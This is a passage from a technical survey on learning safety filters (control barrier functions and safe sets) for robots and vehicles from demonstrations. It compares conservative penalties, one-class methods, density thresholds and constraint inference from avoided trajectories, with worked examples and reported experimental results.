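Tabbara and Sibai add a term to the loss that lowers h in unfamiliar states without requiring it to be negative, since such states may be safe. They adapted the term from conservative Q-learning, which trains a controller from fixed recordings and lowers the estimated value of actions that the recordings don't contain.

For each state x with a safe label, they draw random actions, add the recorded action, and use a learned dynamics model to compute the next state x_v for each action v. The penalty is

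L_c = w_c × average over x of τ ln Σ exp(h(x_v)/τ)

where the sum runs over the actions v. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty mostly lowers whichever next state has the highest h. A smaller τ brings it closer to the true maximum.

The penalty has less force than an unsafe label. Suppose τ is 0.7 and there are two next states, the recorded one with h = 0.2 and a random one. If h is also 0.2 at the random state, that state receives half of the downward push. Its share drops to 36% if h is −0.2 there, and to 4% if h is −2. An unsafe label pushes with full force until h reaches the margin, then stops.

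The difference matters where random actions lead back to demonstrated states. The pushes from one safe state always add up to w_c, while the safe label pushes h up with a weight of 1 whenever h is below its margin. If w_c is below 1 and the pushes are spread evenly, the safe labels outweigh them at the demonstrated states. This fits Tabbara and Sibai's finding that values of w_c above 1 can make the filter too conservative.

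However, their method needs more than safe demonstrations. It requires a definition of failure, recordings that include failures, and someone who can label at least some of the states as safe or unsafe. In principle, the penalty could be used without unsafe labels, and it would rule out a constant h, because lowering h away from the data would reduce the penalty. But the penalty has no margin at which it stops pushing h down, so where h crossed zero would depend on how smooth the network is and how long it trains. Tabbara and Sibai did not test the penalty without unsafe labels.

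The experiments did measure how much the penalty adds to ordinary training on labelled data. For the robot with known positions, it added nothing, since the filter prevented every collision with or without the penalty. In the image version, the penalty cut the share of runs with a collision from 14% to 1.3% and raised the share that reached the goal from 60% to 79%, averaged over three controllers. For the swimmer and the hopper, the table gives the average cost over five controllers, where 1 is the permitted amount.

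| | Swimmer | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.49 | 0.74 |
| Labelled data, no penalty | 2.34 | 0.39 |
| Labelled data with the penalty | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Labelled data, sampled states labelled unsafe (weight 0.5) | 1.33 | 0.37 |
| Labelled data, sampled states labelled unsafe (weight 1) | 2.44 | 0.91 |
| In-distribution barrier function | 5.1 | 2.18 |

The reward for moving fast was only slightly lower with the penalty than with no filter, falling from 0.32 to 0.30 for the swimmer and from 0.29 to 0.28 for the hopper.

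In-distribution barrier functions saw only safe recordings, while the others also learned from real failures, so the last row is not a fair comparison of ways to handle unfamiliar states. The two rows above it are more useful because they use the same data and the same way of sampling states as the penalty, and differ in whether the sampled states get a hard label. The soft penalty did better for both machines, most clearly for the swimmer. However, the researchers tuned it separately for each of three trained networks, and they say more tests are needed to show that either approach is consistently better.

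In another of their experiments, losing most of the data was worse for these networks than having some wrong labels. At first they labelled every state within the speed limit as safe, even in recordings that later broke it. They then took safe labels only from recordings that never broke the limit. This left 135 of the swimmer's 1,686 recordings, and the average cost with the penalty rose from 0.59 to 1.46.

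### Avoiding unfamiliar actions, or letting the learner find them

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, object that methods tied to the distribution of the data tend to underestimate the true safe set. Instead of penalising unfamiliar actions, their method never evaluates h at the states these would lead to. It starts from a known function ℓ, which is negative wherever the system has failed, and works backwards along the recordings:

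h(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of h(x′) }

Here x′ is the next state. A state's safety is the lower of its own distance from failure and the safety of the best state it can lead to. A low enough constant also satisfies this equation, so they mix in some of ℓ(x) at every step to exclude that solution.

The maximum would include actions that nobody recorded. Averaging over the recorded actions avoids this, but it makes h too low because it mixes good actions with poor ones. Tayal and colleagues therefore use an expectile, an average that gives more weight to high values. If half of the recorded actions lead to h = 0 and half to h = 1, the ordinary average is 0.5, while an expectile that weights values above it nine times as heavily as values below it is 0.9. Tayal and colleagues report substantially fewer safety violations than with earlier methods. But the method needs a written safety rule,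 ℓ, so it doesn't help a researcher who has only safe demonstrations.

Vishwakarma and colleagues, who count the learner's own states as unsafe, need neither a rule nor recorded actions. They train h together with this learner, a controller that imitates the expert. For a step from s to s′, they compute

q = h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s))

which is the derivative condition for a system that moves in steps. Training raises q on the expert's steps and lowers it on the learner's. No one has to choose a density threshold, because the learner's own mistakes determine where h goes down. As the learner improves, however, it visits the same states as the expert, and these then carry both labels. Keeping its earlier attempts in the training data, as they do, should soften the problem.

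However, the learner has to act in the environment while it is still making mistakes. In the simulated maze that Vishwakarma and colleagues use for training, it can run into walls, so some of its "unsafe" states may be real failures even though nobody has labeled them as such. Collecting the same information with a real car would require real collisions.

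## One-class methods and density thresholds

One-class methods fit the boundary to the safe states without generating unsafe ones. The simplest starts from a family of shapes, such as boxes or convex sets, and picks the smallest one that contains every recorded state.

### The smallest shape that fits

Suppose the true safe set S is known to be a box, meaning that each state variable has its own lower and upper limit. The smallest box around the recorded states then lies inside S, because S is a box that contains them. If the learned set is this smallest box, it contains no unsafe states, however few recordings there are.

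The box also grows quickly towards the demonstrator's full range. In d dimensions it has 2d faces. If the recorded states are independent draws, the box will, with probability 1 − δ, miss at most a share η of the demonstrator's future states once

n ≥ (2d/η) ln(2d/δ)

For η = δ = 0.05, this gives 351 states in two dimensions and 1,316 in six. The number of states needed to cover a set with balls grows exponentially with d. Real recordings need more states than the formula gives, because states a tenth of a second apart are strongly dependent.

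The share η refers to states the demonstrator would visit, not to safe states in general. If drivers stay within 0.3 m of the centre, the resulting box almost never excludes states they visit, but it leaves out two thirds of the lane.

Whether positive examples are enough to learn S depends on the family of sets that S is assumed to belong to. If S could be any set, the smallest set that fits is the list of recorded states, so nothing has been learned beyond the data. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) give the exact condition in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*. Positive examples are enough if and only if the sets formed by intersecting finitely many members of the family have finite VC dimension. The VC dimension of a collection of sets is the largest number of points that those sets can split into inside and outside in every possible way.

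Boxes can be learned from safe examples alone because an intersection of boxes is a box. Half-planes, though simpler, cannot, because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) credits this negative result to Natarajan (1987). Suppose the recorded states are scattered around a circle. The safe half-plane contains all of them, but its edge could cut through any gap between two neighbours. A learner that must accept no unsafe states has to exclude every gap, so it rejects nearly every new state on the circle. According to *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025), learning half-planes this way remains impossible even when safe states are guaranteed a minimum share of the probability.

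Natarajan also identified the families from which a learner can return a member with no false positives, and conjectured that allowing a few false positives would not add any families. Ben-David and colleagues disproved this. The version that allows no false positives is more useful for a safety filter, because a false positive labels an unsafe state as safe.

The learned set doesn't have to belong to the family, and requiring it to can cause errors. If S is a half-plane, the smallest convex set around the recordings is safe, but any half-plane that contains the recordings also contains states that might be unsafe. In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) note that a learner that must return a member of the family either risks false positives or omits some of the observed positives.

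*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) shows that a learner can learn more families if it can also ask whether points of its choosing belong to the class. For a machine, this means asking an engineer whether a particular state is safe, or testing that state.

### When a convex hull is safe

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The convex hull of the recordings is the smallest convex set that contains them, and it lies in S whenever S is convex. When drivers circle a statue in a car park, S is not convex and the hull contains the statue.

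A safe state must lie in S, and the machine must be able to stay in S from there. Suppose two safe states of a car in its lane are recorded, one 0.7 m right of the centre with no drift and one at the centre with a rightward drift of 1 m/s. The smallest box around them also contains the state 0.7 m right of the centre with a rightward drift of 1 m/s, from which no steering can keep the car in its lane. The convex hull contains only the line segment between the two recorded states, and the car can stay in its lane from every point on it.

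The hull works here because the car's dynamics are linear and both its lane and its range of steering are convex. If the car can stay safe forever from each of two states, then from their average it can apply the average of the two action sequences. Its motion will be the average of the two motions, which stays in S. The maximal safe set is therefore convex and contains the hull. If every recording ends at rest or joins another, the averaged motion never leaves the hull either, so the hull can be made forward invariant.

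Few machines meet these conditions exactly. A car's motion depends on the sine and cosine of its heading, so its dynamics are not linear. For the two aircraft, S is not convex because each may pass on either side of the other.

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) obtain a safety guarantee without requiring linear dynamics by taking the convex hull of behaviours rather than states. They describe each demonstrator by features such as speed and closeness to other cars, summed over each run with later steps counting less, then averaged over runs. A behaviour is safe if certain costs stay below their limits. The costs and limits can be unknown, but each cost must be a weighted sum of the features. Each cost of a mixture of safe demonstrators is then a weighted average of their individual costs, so it stays below its limit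 and the mixture is safe too.

Mixing behaviours is different from averaging positions. If one driver passes the statue on the left and another on the right, mixing their behaviours means choosing one route at random at the start and following it. Either route avoids the statue, but the average of their positions would hit it. The guarantee therefore applies to whole behaviours, and a safety filter cannot use it to decide whether a particular state is safe. The guarantee also fails if the features omit the danger, for example if they describe traffic but not potholes.

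Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe. For any behaviour outside the hull, there are possible constraints that it would break and under which every demonstrator would still have acted the same way. The same problem arises with the two roads that have identical recordings.

They tested the method on a simulated road junction, where it learned from left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. The resulting behaviour was safe, and with about 200 demonstrations it also scored well. When the optimiser found no solution inside the hull, the car waited before the junction. Methods for inferring the demonstrators' rewards mostly avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and distances to other vehicles.

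The theory assumes exact averages for each demonstrator, and estimating them takes many runs. With five features, three constraints, ten demonstrators and a discount of 0.9 per step, the formula requires about 16,000 runs from each demonstrator. That many runs keep every total cost, which can reach 10, within 0.1 of its limit with 95% confidence.

### Enclosing balls and the one-class support vector machine

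Another simple choice of shape is a ball. To keep a few stray states from inflating it, the usual method lets some fall outside at a price. With centre a, radius R and n recorded states, it solves

minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here ξᵢ measures how far state i lies outside the ball, and the researcher chooses ν between 0 and 1. At most a share ν of the n states can lie outside. If more than νn did, enlarging R² slightly would reduce the second term by more than it increased the first. With 10,000 states and ν = 0.01, at most 100 lie outside.

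A ball is too rigid for most safe sets. The one-class support vector machine, which Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999) introduced in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, allows curved and even separate regions. It maps each state x to a point Φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions, and looks for a flat surface there that separates the mapped states from the origin:

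minimise ½‖w‖² − b + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ b − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The solution has the form

h(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − b

where k is usually a bell-shaped bump centred on xᵢ, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. Only states on or outside the boundary get a positive weight. The parameter ν limits the share left out, for the same reason as before. When k is such a bump, an enclosing ball in the mapped space gives the same boundary. At ν = 1 all the weights are equal, and h is an ordinary estimate of how densely the recordings lie, minus a threshold.

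The learned safe set should include every demonstrated state, unless a sensor fault corrupted the state or a safety violation went unnoticed. In a one-class SVM, a small ν limits how many demonstrated states are excluded, but it doesn't prevent the set from including unsafe states. Whether it does depends mainly on the kernel width.

For example, suppose the data are two positions, 1 m to the left and 1 m to the right of a statue, and ν is so small that the learned set must include both, whatever the width of the bumps. The width still determines whether the set includes the statue. With a width of 1 m, the sum of bumps is 0.61 at the statue and 0.57 at the recorded positions, so the statue is included. With a width of 0.5 m, the sum is 0.14 at the statue and 0.50 at the recorded positions, so the statue is excluded.

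### What a union of balls converges to

The demonstrated region D is also a one-class estimate. In 1980, Devroye and Wise proposed estimating a distribution's support, the region in which it can produce samples, by a union of balls around the sample points.

Its accuracy depends on how small the balls can be. They must be large enough to leave no holes, which for n independent states spread over a region of ordinary shape requires a radius of the order of

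(ln n / n)^(1/d)

The union then extends beyond the support by at most one radius, so the boundary error shrinks at the same rate. For a region one unit across and a million states, the expression is about 0.004 in two dimensions and 0.15 in six. As with the shell samples, halving it in six dimensions takes roughly 64 times as many states.

With a stronger assumption about the support's shape, fewer extra states are needed to reduce the error. If the support is convex with a smooth boundary and the states are spread evenly over it, halving the convex hull's error in six dimensions takes about 11 times as many states.

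Robey and colleagues keep the radius at whatever the clearance assumption allows, while Devroye and Wise's statistical version shrinks it as the data grow. In the limit, the union no longer extends past what the demonstrator visits, so the clearance assumption becomes unnecessary. With any finite number of recordings, the union still extends somewhat too far, and even in the limit it reflects only the demonstrator's habits.

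### Turning the boundary into a barrier function

None of these objectives includes the dynamics. They give a region, and sometimes a smooth function that is positive inside it, but they don't ensure that some allowed action satisfies the derivative condition at the region's boundary.

If drivers stay within 0.3 m of the centre and drift at up to 0.2 m/s, the box around their states fails for the same reason as the lane rule alone. No steering can immediately stop a car at the right-hand edge from drifting out. Every box in these two variables has the same fault.

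An ellipse can work. With half-width A in position and half-height B in drift, let

h = 1 − y²/A² − v²/B²

Then h′ = −2v(y/A² + u/B²), and the steering u = −yB²/A² keeps h constant. This requires steering of at most B²/A. For A = 0.3 m and B = 0.2 m/s, that is 0.13 m/s², well within the limit of 2 m/s². An ellipse of the same width that reaches 1 m/s would require 3.3 m/s², so it is not a valid safe set for this car. A one-class method could return either ellipse, depending on the data.

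One remedy is to add the derivative term from the three-term loss, so that training adjusts the boundary to what the machine can do. Another is to treat the one-class region as the written safety rule and compute the largest forward invariant set inside it. In the box, this means subtracting the stopping distance v²/4, which is at most 1 cm. The amount subtracted would be far larger for a machine with weak actuators. The computation is hard for systems with many state variables, as it is with a real rule. Neither remedy helps if the region contains a pothole.

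### What evenly spread negatives compute

Engineers often turn a one-class problem into ordinary classification by scattering artificial points labeled unsafe over the whole state space. Many of these points land on safe states, and some land on states the demonstrator visited. If h can take any value at any state and we ignore the derivative term, we can work out the result exactly.

Let p(x) be the density of the demonstrated states and q(x) the density of the artificial points. Let W₊ be the number of demonstrated states times their weight in the loss, and W₋ the same product for the artificial points. The expected loss at state x, per unit of volume, is

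W₊ p(x) [m₁ − h(x)]₊ + W₋ q(x) [m₂ + h(x)]₊

Between −m₂ and m₁, raising h by one unit lowers the first term by W₊p(x) and raises the second by W₋q(x). The cheapest value is therefore m₁ if W₊p(x) is larger, and −m₂ if W₋q(x) is larger. Training classifies a state as safe when

W₊ p(x) > W₋ q(x)

The margins set the height of h on each side but have no effect on where it changes sign.

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, prove the corresponding result for classifiers in general. They also show that a support vector machine trained with a suitably weighted hinge loss approaches the best possible classification as both sets of points grow.

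Suppose the demonstrations follow a one-dimensional standard normal distribution and the artificial points are uniform on [−5, 5], so q = 0.1. With equal weights, the outcome depends on the number of artificial points.

| Artificial points per demonstrated state | Density needed to count as safe | Learned safe set | Demonstrated states left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | \|x\| < 2.04 | 4.2% |
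| 1 | 0.1 | \|x\| < 1.66 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 0.4 | empty | 100% |

The last set is empty because the standard normal density never exceeds 0.399. A constant h = −m₂ then minimizes the training loss, whereas training without unsafe points can produce a constant positive h.

The learned set also depends on the range of the artificial points. Spreading the same number of points over [−50, 50] lowers q to 0.01 and widens the learned set to |x| < 2.72, even though the system and the demonstrations are unchanged.

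A density threshold classifies states by how much time the demonstrator spends in them, which is a poor guide to danger. For example, a robot on a 2 m rail with an obstacle at 1.01 m might spend half its time parked at 1.00 m, but cross the stretch from 0.2 to 0.4 m so quickly that it spends only 0.1% of its time there. With as many artificial points as recorded states, spread evenly along the rail, a position needs a density of 0.5 per metre to be classified as safe.

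The fast stretch has a density of 0.005 per metre, a hundredth of the threshold, so the learned function classifies it as unsafe and the filter blocks a crossing that the robot made safely every day. Near the parking position, the learned set is too large. If the network can resolve positions only to about 2 cm, the parked states act like a bell curve of that width, and its density does not fall to 0.5 per metre until 4.9 cm past the mark. The learned set then contains 3.9 cm of the obstacle. The threshold therefore excludes rare safe states and includes unsafe states close to those the robot visits often enough.

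More recordings of the same kind do not fix either error, because the proportions stay the same. Lowering the threshold can keep the fast stretch, but it pushes the boundary further into the obstacle.

This competition mostly doesn't affect artificial points in a shell, because they lie where there are no demonstrations. It does affect points generated from unlikely actions when they land on recorded states. Steinwart and colleagues warn that their justification covers only points drawn from the chosen reference distribution, with a matching weight, and that other ways of sampling may perform badly.

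In their view, choosing that distribution and the threshold defines what counts as an anomaly. This is reasonable when the aim is to flag unusual events for a person to inspect. But a safety filter acts on the label without human review, so its designer needs a reason to believe that unusual states are dangerous.

Their largest test used the outgoing network traffic of one computer over 16 months, with each hour summarised by 12 numbers. They trained on 4,000 of these hours and 10,000 artificial points. The classifier trained with the artificial points did much better than a one-class support vector machine at nearly every threshold, and about as well as a Gaussian mixture model. However, the score measured how well each method recovered the chosen density level, which, as they acknowledge, the one-class machine is not designed to do. No hour was labelled as an intrusion, so the test is weak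 evidence of how well the methods detect harm.

### Recordings with a few labels

The threshold becomes far more useful when real but unlabelled recordings replace the artificial points. Suppose a company has some driving that it knows to be safe, and a large archive in which a share π of the states is safe but nobody has marked which. According to Steinwart and colleagues, the ratio W₋/W₊ should then be 1/(2π), with p now standing for the safe driving and q for the archive. If 90% of the archive is safe, the ratio is 0.56.

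Comparing a state's density in the demonstrations with its density in the archive removes the penalty on rare states. A safe state that is rare in the demonstrations is equally rare in the archive, so the rule still classifies it as safe. The rule classifies a state as unsafe if it occurs only in the archive. This assumes that the demonstrations are typical of all the safe driving in the archive. If the demonstrators were unusually careful and the archive includes bolder drivers who safely strayed 0.6 m from the centre, the rule will wrongly classify those drivers' states as unsafe.

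Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, work with recordings that sometimes end in a collision. They label states from collision-free runs as safe and the collision state itself as unsafe. The nine states before a collision stay unlabelled, because it is unclear when the crash became unavoidable. Training then fills in these labels:

1. A network called the actor proposes the action that leads to the safest familiar next state.
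2. The dynamics model predicts that next state.
3. The unlabelled state counts as safe if h is positive at the predicted state and a separate check finds the predicted state familiar. Otherwise it counts as unsafe.

The familiarity check uses two classifiers trained with different penalties for the two kinds of error. If they classify a state differently, the method treats it as unfamiliar. Without this check, the method could accept a state based on an extrapolated value of h. Labelling starts only after the first tenth of training, when h has begun to take shape.

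The derivative condition uses the actor's proposed action instead of the recorded one, so careless driving in the recordings is not treated as evidence that a state is unsafe. The loss has no margins, so h = 0 everywhere would incur no penalty. To prevent h from collapsing towards zero, the method divides it by its average over a sample of safe states.

A test with a real wheeled robot began with 40 minutes of driving it by hand among pedestrians, made up of 15 minutes of successful driving and 25 minutes of deliberate failures. The state had 11 variables, including the recent positions of each pedestrian, and the robot's speed was capped at 0.22 m/s. Each method was then tested in 30 runs.

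| Method | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 28 |
| Standard learned barrier function | 14 |
| Repulsion from nearby obstacles | 24 |
| Navigation software, ROS 1 | 24 |
| Navigation software, ROS 2 | 26 |

The gap between the method and the standard barrier function is large, but two runs out of 30 are too few to distinguish the method from the better navigation software. All of the method's failures involved pedestrians who moved in ways the recordings did not contain.

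It is hard to tell how much of the success is due to the learned h, since the robot's controller also discarded every action that led to an unfamiliar state. In simulation, training without the familiarity check was noticeably slower. The method cannot start from safe demonstrations alone, because the labels spread outwards from real collisions and the familiarity check needs unsafe examples.

### Filters that count unfamiliar states as failures

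A filter can also apply the one-class idea while the machine is running. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a filter that works on a compressed representation of the machine's observations and measures how much several predictions of the next state disagree. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter gives the transition a fixed negative score, as it would a failure.

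Training then uses a value function to carry these scores back from later states to earlier ones. The filter rejects a proposed action if the next step is too uncertain, or if its value is too low because of high uncertainty further ahead. It can therefore stop a car heading for an unfamiliar stretch of road while the car still has room to brake. A plain one-class boundary checks only the next state, so it may reject the action too late.

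With safe demonstrations alone, unfamiliarity would have to be the only kind of failure. An ideal version of this filter would then keep the system in the largest forward invariant part of the familiar region. The disagreement threshold would set the size of the familiar region, much as ν, the width of the bump or the number of artificial points does in the other methods. Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of unfamiliarity, as Castañeda and colleagues' tests of an ensemble filter showed, and looking further ahead does not help if the models all make the same wrong prediction.

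## Counterexamples from trajectories the demonstrator avoided

A state missing from the recordings is more likely to be unsafe if the demonstrator had a reason to go there. Suppose drivers have to cross the car park from one side to the other, and all of them follow the rim of a 40 m wide circle in the middle. Each drives 63 m around the circle instead of 40 m straight across, which suggests that something, such as a statue, stands in the way. The drivers doing laps gave no such evidence because they had no reason to cross the middle.

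This inference requires knowing what the demonstrator was trying to do. That knowledge can be an objective to minimize, such as distance or time, or a reference controller for the same task. Suppose the objective is known and the demonstration minimizes it among all trajectories that break no safety rule. Then any trajectory with a lower value that the machine could have followed between the same two points must break a rule somewhere. This does not identify where on the trajectory the unsafe state lies.

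### Sampling cheaper trajectories

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this argument into an algorithm. They assume that the cost, the dynamics, the limits on the action, and the start and goal of each demonstration are known. Their program then collects cheaper trajectories by hit-and-run sampling:

1. Treat the demonstrated trajectory as a single point in a space that has one coordinate for every state variable and action at every time step.
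2. Pick a random direction in that space.
3. Find how far the point can move in that direction before the trajectory costs more than the demonstration or breaks another known limit.
4. Jump to a random point on that stretch, store it, and continue from there.

In the long run, the samples spread evenly over all the lower-cost trajectories. With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, these trajectories fill an ellipsoid, and the ends of the stretch in step 3 are the roots of a quadratic equation. For other systems, the program has to find usable points by trial and error, which takes longer.

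An integer program then looks for the unsafe states. It divides the state space into cells and gives each cell a variable O, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Every trajectory contributes one condition:

sum of O over the cells of a demonstration = 0

sum of O over the cells of a cheaper trajectory ≥ 1

Usually, many assignments meet all the conditions. To test whether a particular cell must be unsafe, the program sets it to safe and checks whether any assignment still meets the conditions. If none does, the cell is unsafe in every assignment that meets them.

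Any cell on a long trajectory that the demonstration didn't visit could be the unsafe one. Chou and colleagues therefore keep most of a demonstration fixed and resample only a short piece. If the new trajectory does better on the demonstrator's objective and differs from the demonstration in a single state, that state must be unsafe.

### A small grid

Suppose a robot moves on a grid with rows A to C and columns 1 to 5, and can step to any of the eight neighbouring cells. A straight step has length 1 and a diagonal step has length 1.41. The demonstrator makes two trips.

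The first trip goes from B1 to B5 through A2, A3 and A4, and has length 4.83. The only shorter route runs straight along row B and has length 4, so at least one of B2, B3 and B4 is unsafe. The second trip goes from C3 to A3 through B2, and has length 2.83. The only shorter route has length 2, and B3 is the only cell between its ends, so B3 must be unsafe.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
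| A | open | safe | safe | safe | open |
| B | safe | safe | unsafe | open | safe |
| C | open | open | safe | open | open |

The two trips don't show whether B4 is safe. An unsafe B3 is enough to explain the first trip, and on the second, a detour through B4 would have been as long as the one through B2. A trip from C4 to A4 would show whether B4 is safe, because the demonstrator would either drive through it or take a longer route around it.

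The demonstrations alone leave eight unvisited cells and therefore 2⁸ = 256 possible unsafe sets. The better routes that the demonstrator avoided reduce these to 128. Chou and colleagues got a larger reduction on a 5 by 5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle, where four demonstrations left 256 possible sets and the avoided shorter routes cut them to 3. No further demonstration could distinguish these three, because no task has a shorter route through just one of the two doubtful cells.

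### Only the rim of an obstacle can be settled

We can be certain that a state is unsafe only if it lies on a trajectory with a lower objective value than the demonstration's and every other state on that trajectory is known to be safe. The machine must therefore be able to reach the unsafe state from a safe one in one time step. Chou and colleagues prove that, for this reason, only an outer layer of the unsafe set can be identified with certainty, and that this layer shrinks to the boundary as the time step shrinks.

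A thin layer is less of a problem for a barrier function than for a map of obstacles because, as with the shell, h only has to be negative in a layer that the system cannot jump over. But the layer must have no gaps, and it can have some depending on what the demonstrator minimizes. If a driver minimizes path length, no alternative to a straight stretch of the demonstration is shorter, so a driver who passes alongside a long straight wall reveals nothing about the wall.

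Chou and colleagues call the set of settled cells a conservative estimate because, under their conditions on the grid and the obstacle, it contains only cells that are truly unsafe. For a safety filter, this errs on the less cautious side, because an unsafe cell that stays open may end up inside C as a false safe error. Treating every open cell as unsafe prevents this, but confines the machine to the cells the demonstrator visited. As a compromise, Chou and colleagues also tried choosing the consistent assignment in which neighbouring cells agree most. This gave more accurate maps in their tests but comes with no guarantee.

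Their grid becomes impractical when the constraint depends on more than a few variables. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, replace it with a neural network, and replace the known dynamics with a model learned from the demonstrations. They add random noise to short stretches of the expert's actions, simulate the results, and keep the variants with higher reward than the original. They include an estimate of the reward still available after the stretch ends, since a variant could otherwise score higher by speeding into a dead end. Training then raises the network's average output over each kept variant above a margin. This attributes the violation to the whole stretch, although the proof guarantees only one unsafe state in it.

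In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true obstacles averaged 0.71 (shared area divided by combined area). An earlier method reached 0.43, even though it also learned from recordings that could contain violations. In five robot simulations, controllers trained on the new method's labels broke the hidden rule 35% to 97% less often than those trained with the earlier method. Zhang and colleagues list the need for a known reward as a limitation.

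### Training a classifier against a reference controller

Yang and Sibai use a reference controller instead of a cost. They train two networks, the barrier function h and a classifier c that is meant to be high at unsafe states. Both start at zero everywhere, and each round has four steps:

1. Run the reference controller in simulation from random starting states. Label each state it visits unsafe if c is at least a threshold δ, and safe otherwise.
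2. Fit h to these labels with the three-term loss. The derivative condition applies to steps that begin and end in states labelled safe.
3. Run the reference controller again, this time behind a safety filter that uses h.
4. Train c towards 1 at the states visited in step 3 and towards −1 at the expert's states.

The last round stops after step 2.

In the first round, c is zero, which is below δ, so every state is labeled safe. A constant h then fits the labels perfectly, and the filter allows every action. The robot drives straight into the obstacle, where the expert never went, and c rises there. In the next round, those states are labeled unsafe, the filter steers the robot elsewhere, and c is trained on the new differences between the robot's behavior and the expert's.

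The meaning of δ follows from the squared error that Yang and Sibai use to train c. Suppose that near some state there are a states from the filtered controller and b from the expert. If c can take any value there, minimising a(1 − c)² + b(1 + c)² gives

c = (a − b)/(a + b)

This is at least δ when a/b is at least (1 + δ)/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.6, the value used for a simple robot and a drone, a state counts as unsafe if the filtered controller visits it at least four times as often as the expert. With δ = 0.3, used for a pendulum, about 1.9 times is enough. A state that both seldom visit is not automatically unsafe, as it would be under a plain density threshold, but the expert still has to visit it for it to count as safe. In the robot test, c also marked the open floor far from the obstacle as unsafe, because the demonstrations stayed near the middle.

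Performance depends strongly on δ, and Yang and Sibai suggest trying several values and keeping the one that does best on validation data. If doing well includes having few collisions, someone must be able to recognise a failure. A researcher with only more safe demonstrations could detect a δ that rejects too much, but not one that accepts too much.

Fitting h anew in every round is slow, so a faster variant was also tested that fits h only in the last round. Until then, a grid search replaces the filter. It divides the range of actions into cells, simulates the action at the centre of each cell for one time step, and discards actions that lead to a state where c is at least δ. Of the rest, it picks the one closest to the reference controller's action. For the simple robot, with a grid of 50 by 50 actions, this cut training time by 62% with little effect on performance. For the drone, it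 cut training time by only 20%, and the resulting filter allowed more crashes. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of action components. At 50 values each, four components give 6.25 million cells to search at every time step.

The final labels come from the unfiltered reference controller, even though filtered trajectories are also available. By then c has nearly converged, so the filtered controller rarely enters a state that c classifies as unsafe, and its trajectories would provide too few unsafe examples for h.

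### When the labels match the states from which failure is unavoidable

Control theorists call the states outside the maximal safe set the backward reachable tube, or backward reachable set, of the obstacle. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy et al., 2025) proves that an ideal version of the method recovers exactly this set.

The first step of the proof is that an expert who never hits the obstacle also never enters a state from which hitting it is unavoidable, so forbidding the obstacle and forbidding the whole tube produce the same demonstrations. The second step is that a perfect classifier assigns each state the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's, which is infinite for states that only the learner visits. For the car in its lane, the state 0.7 m from the centre with an outward drift of 1 m/s would be labelled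 unsafe without anyone calculating a stopping distance.

The result requires an exact classifier and an exactly optimal controller. It also requires the expert and the learner to act with some randomness, so that the learner reaches every state and the expert reaches every state outside the tube.

The theorem's result depends mostly on the last requirement. If the learner goes everywhere, the classifier is infinite exactly where the expert is absent, whatever goal the learner pursues. The theorem therefore doesn't use the inference that better routes the expert avoided are unsafe. Under the theorem, an expert reveals the edge of the maximal safe set by covering the whole set, but careful drivers who stay within 0.3 m of the centre don't cover it.

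Yang and Sibai adapted an algorithm from *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023), which describes the same mechanism as a fault. If the learner can reach every state and the expert performs only one task, training pushes the classifier to forbid everything the expert did not do. The paper's remedy is to pool demonstrations of several tasks that share a safety rule. In the example of the two roads with identical recordings, it would help to include drivers who have to pull over on the right, because they would use the strip of clean asphalt and avoid the one with potholes.

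They tested this with a simulated four-legged robot that had ten tasks in a maze. A network trained on one task put walls across open corridors and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. A network trained on all ten approximately recovered the real walls. Training ten separate networks and averaging their outputs, or taking the maximum, did not work. Exact recovery is much more demanding, since Kim and colleagues show that it can require as many different optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, which is up to 120 for the small grid with 15 cells and eight moves.

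Qadri and colleagues tested their claim with two simulated cars, one agile and one sluggish, that had to get past a round obstacle. They trained on about 200 demonstrations for each car, with many starts and goals, and compared the learned sets with tubes computed from the known obstacle. The sets resembled the tubes, and the sluggish car's set was larger, as it should be. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to places the demonstrations covered poorly.

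The labels depend on the machine because the tube does. Labels learned from a sluggish car exclude states that an agile car could handle, while labels from an agile car mark as safe some states from which a sluggish car cannot escape. Qadri and colleagues point out that this second error does little harm if a planner then computes the sluggish car's own limits. Fitting h directly to the labels is riskier. If the labels come from an empty van, h will make false safe errors once the van is loaded.

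### Detours for other reasons, and wrong costs

The method treats every unnecessary detour as a sign of danger. But drivers may go around the middle of the car park because it is cobbled and uncomfortable, because they always have, or because they misjudged the distance. In each case the direct route is safe, but the method labels it unsafe. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that their classifier becomes too conservative when the expert departs from the reference controller inside the safe set.

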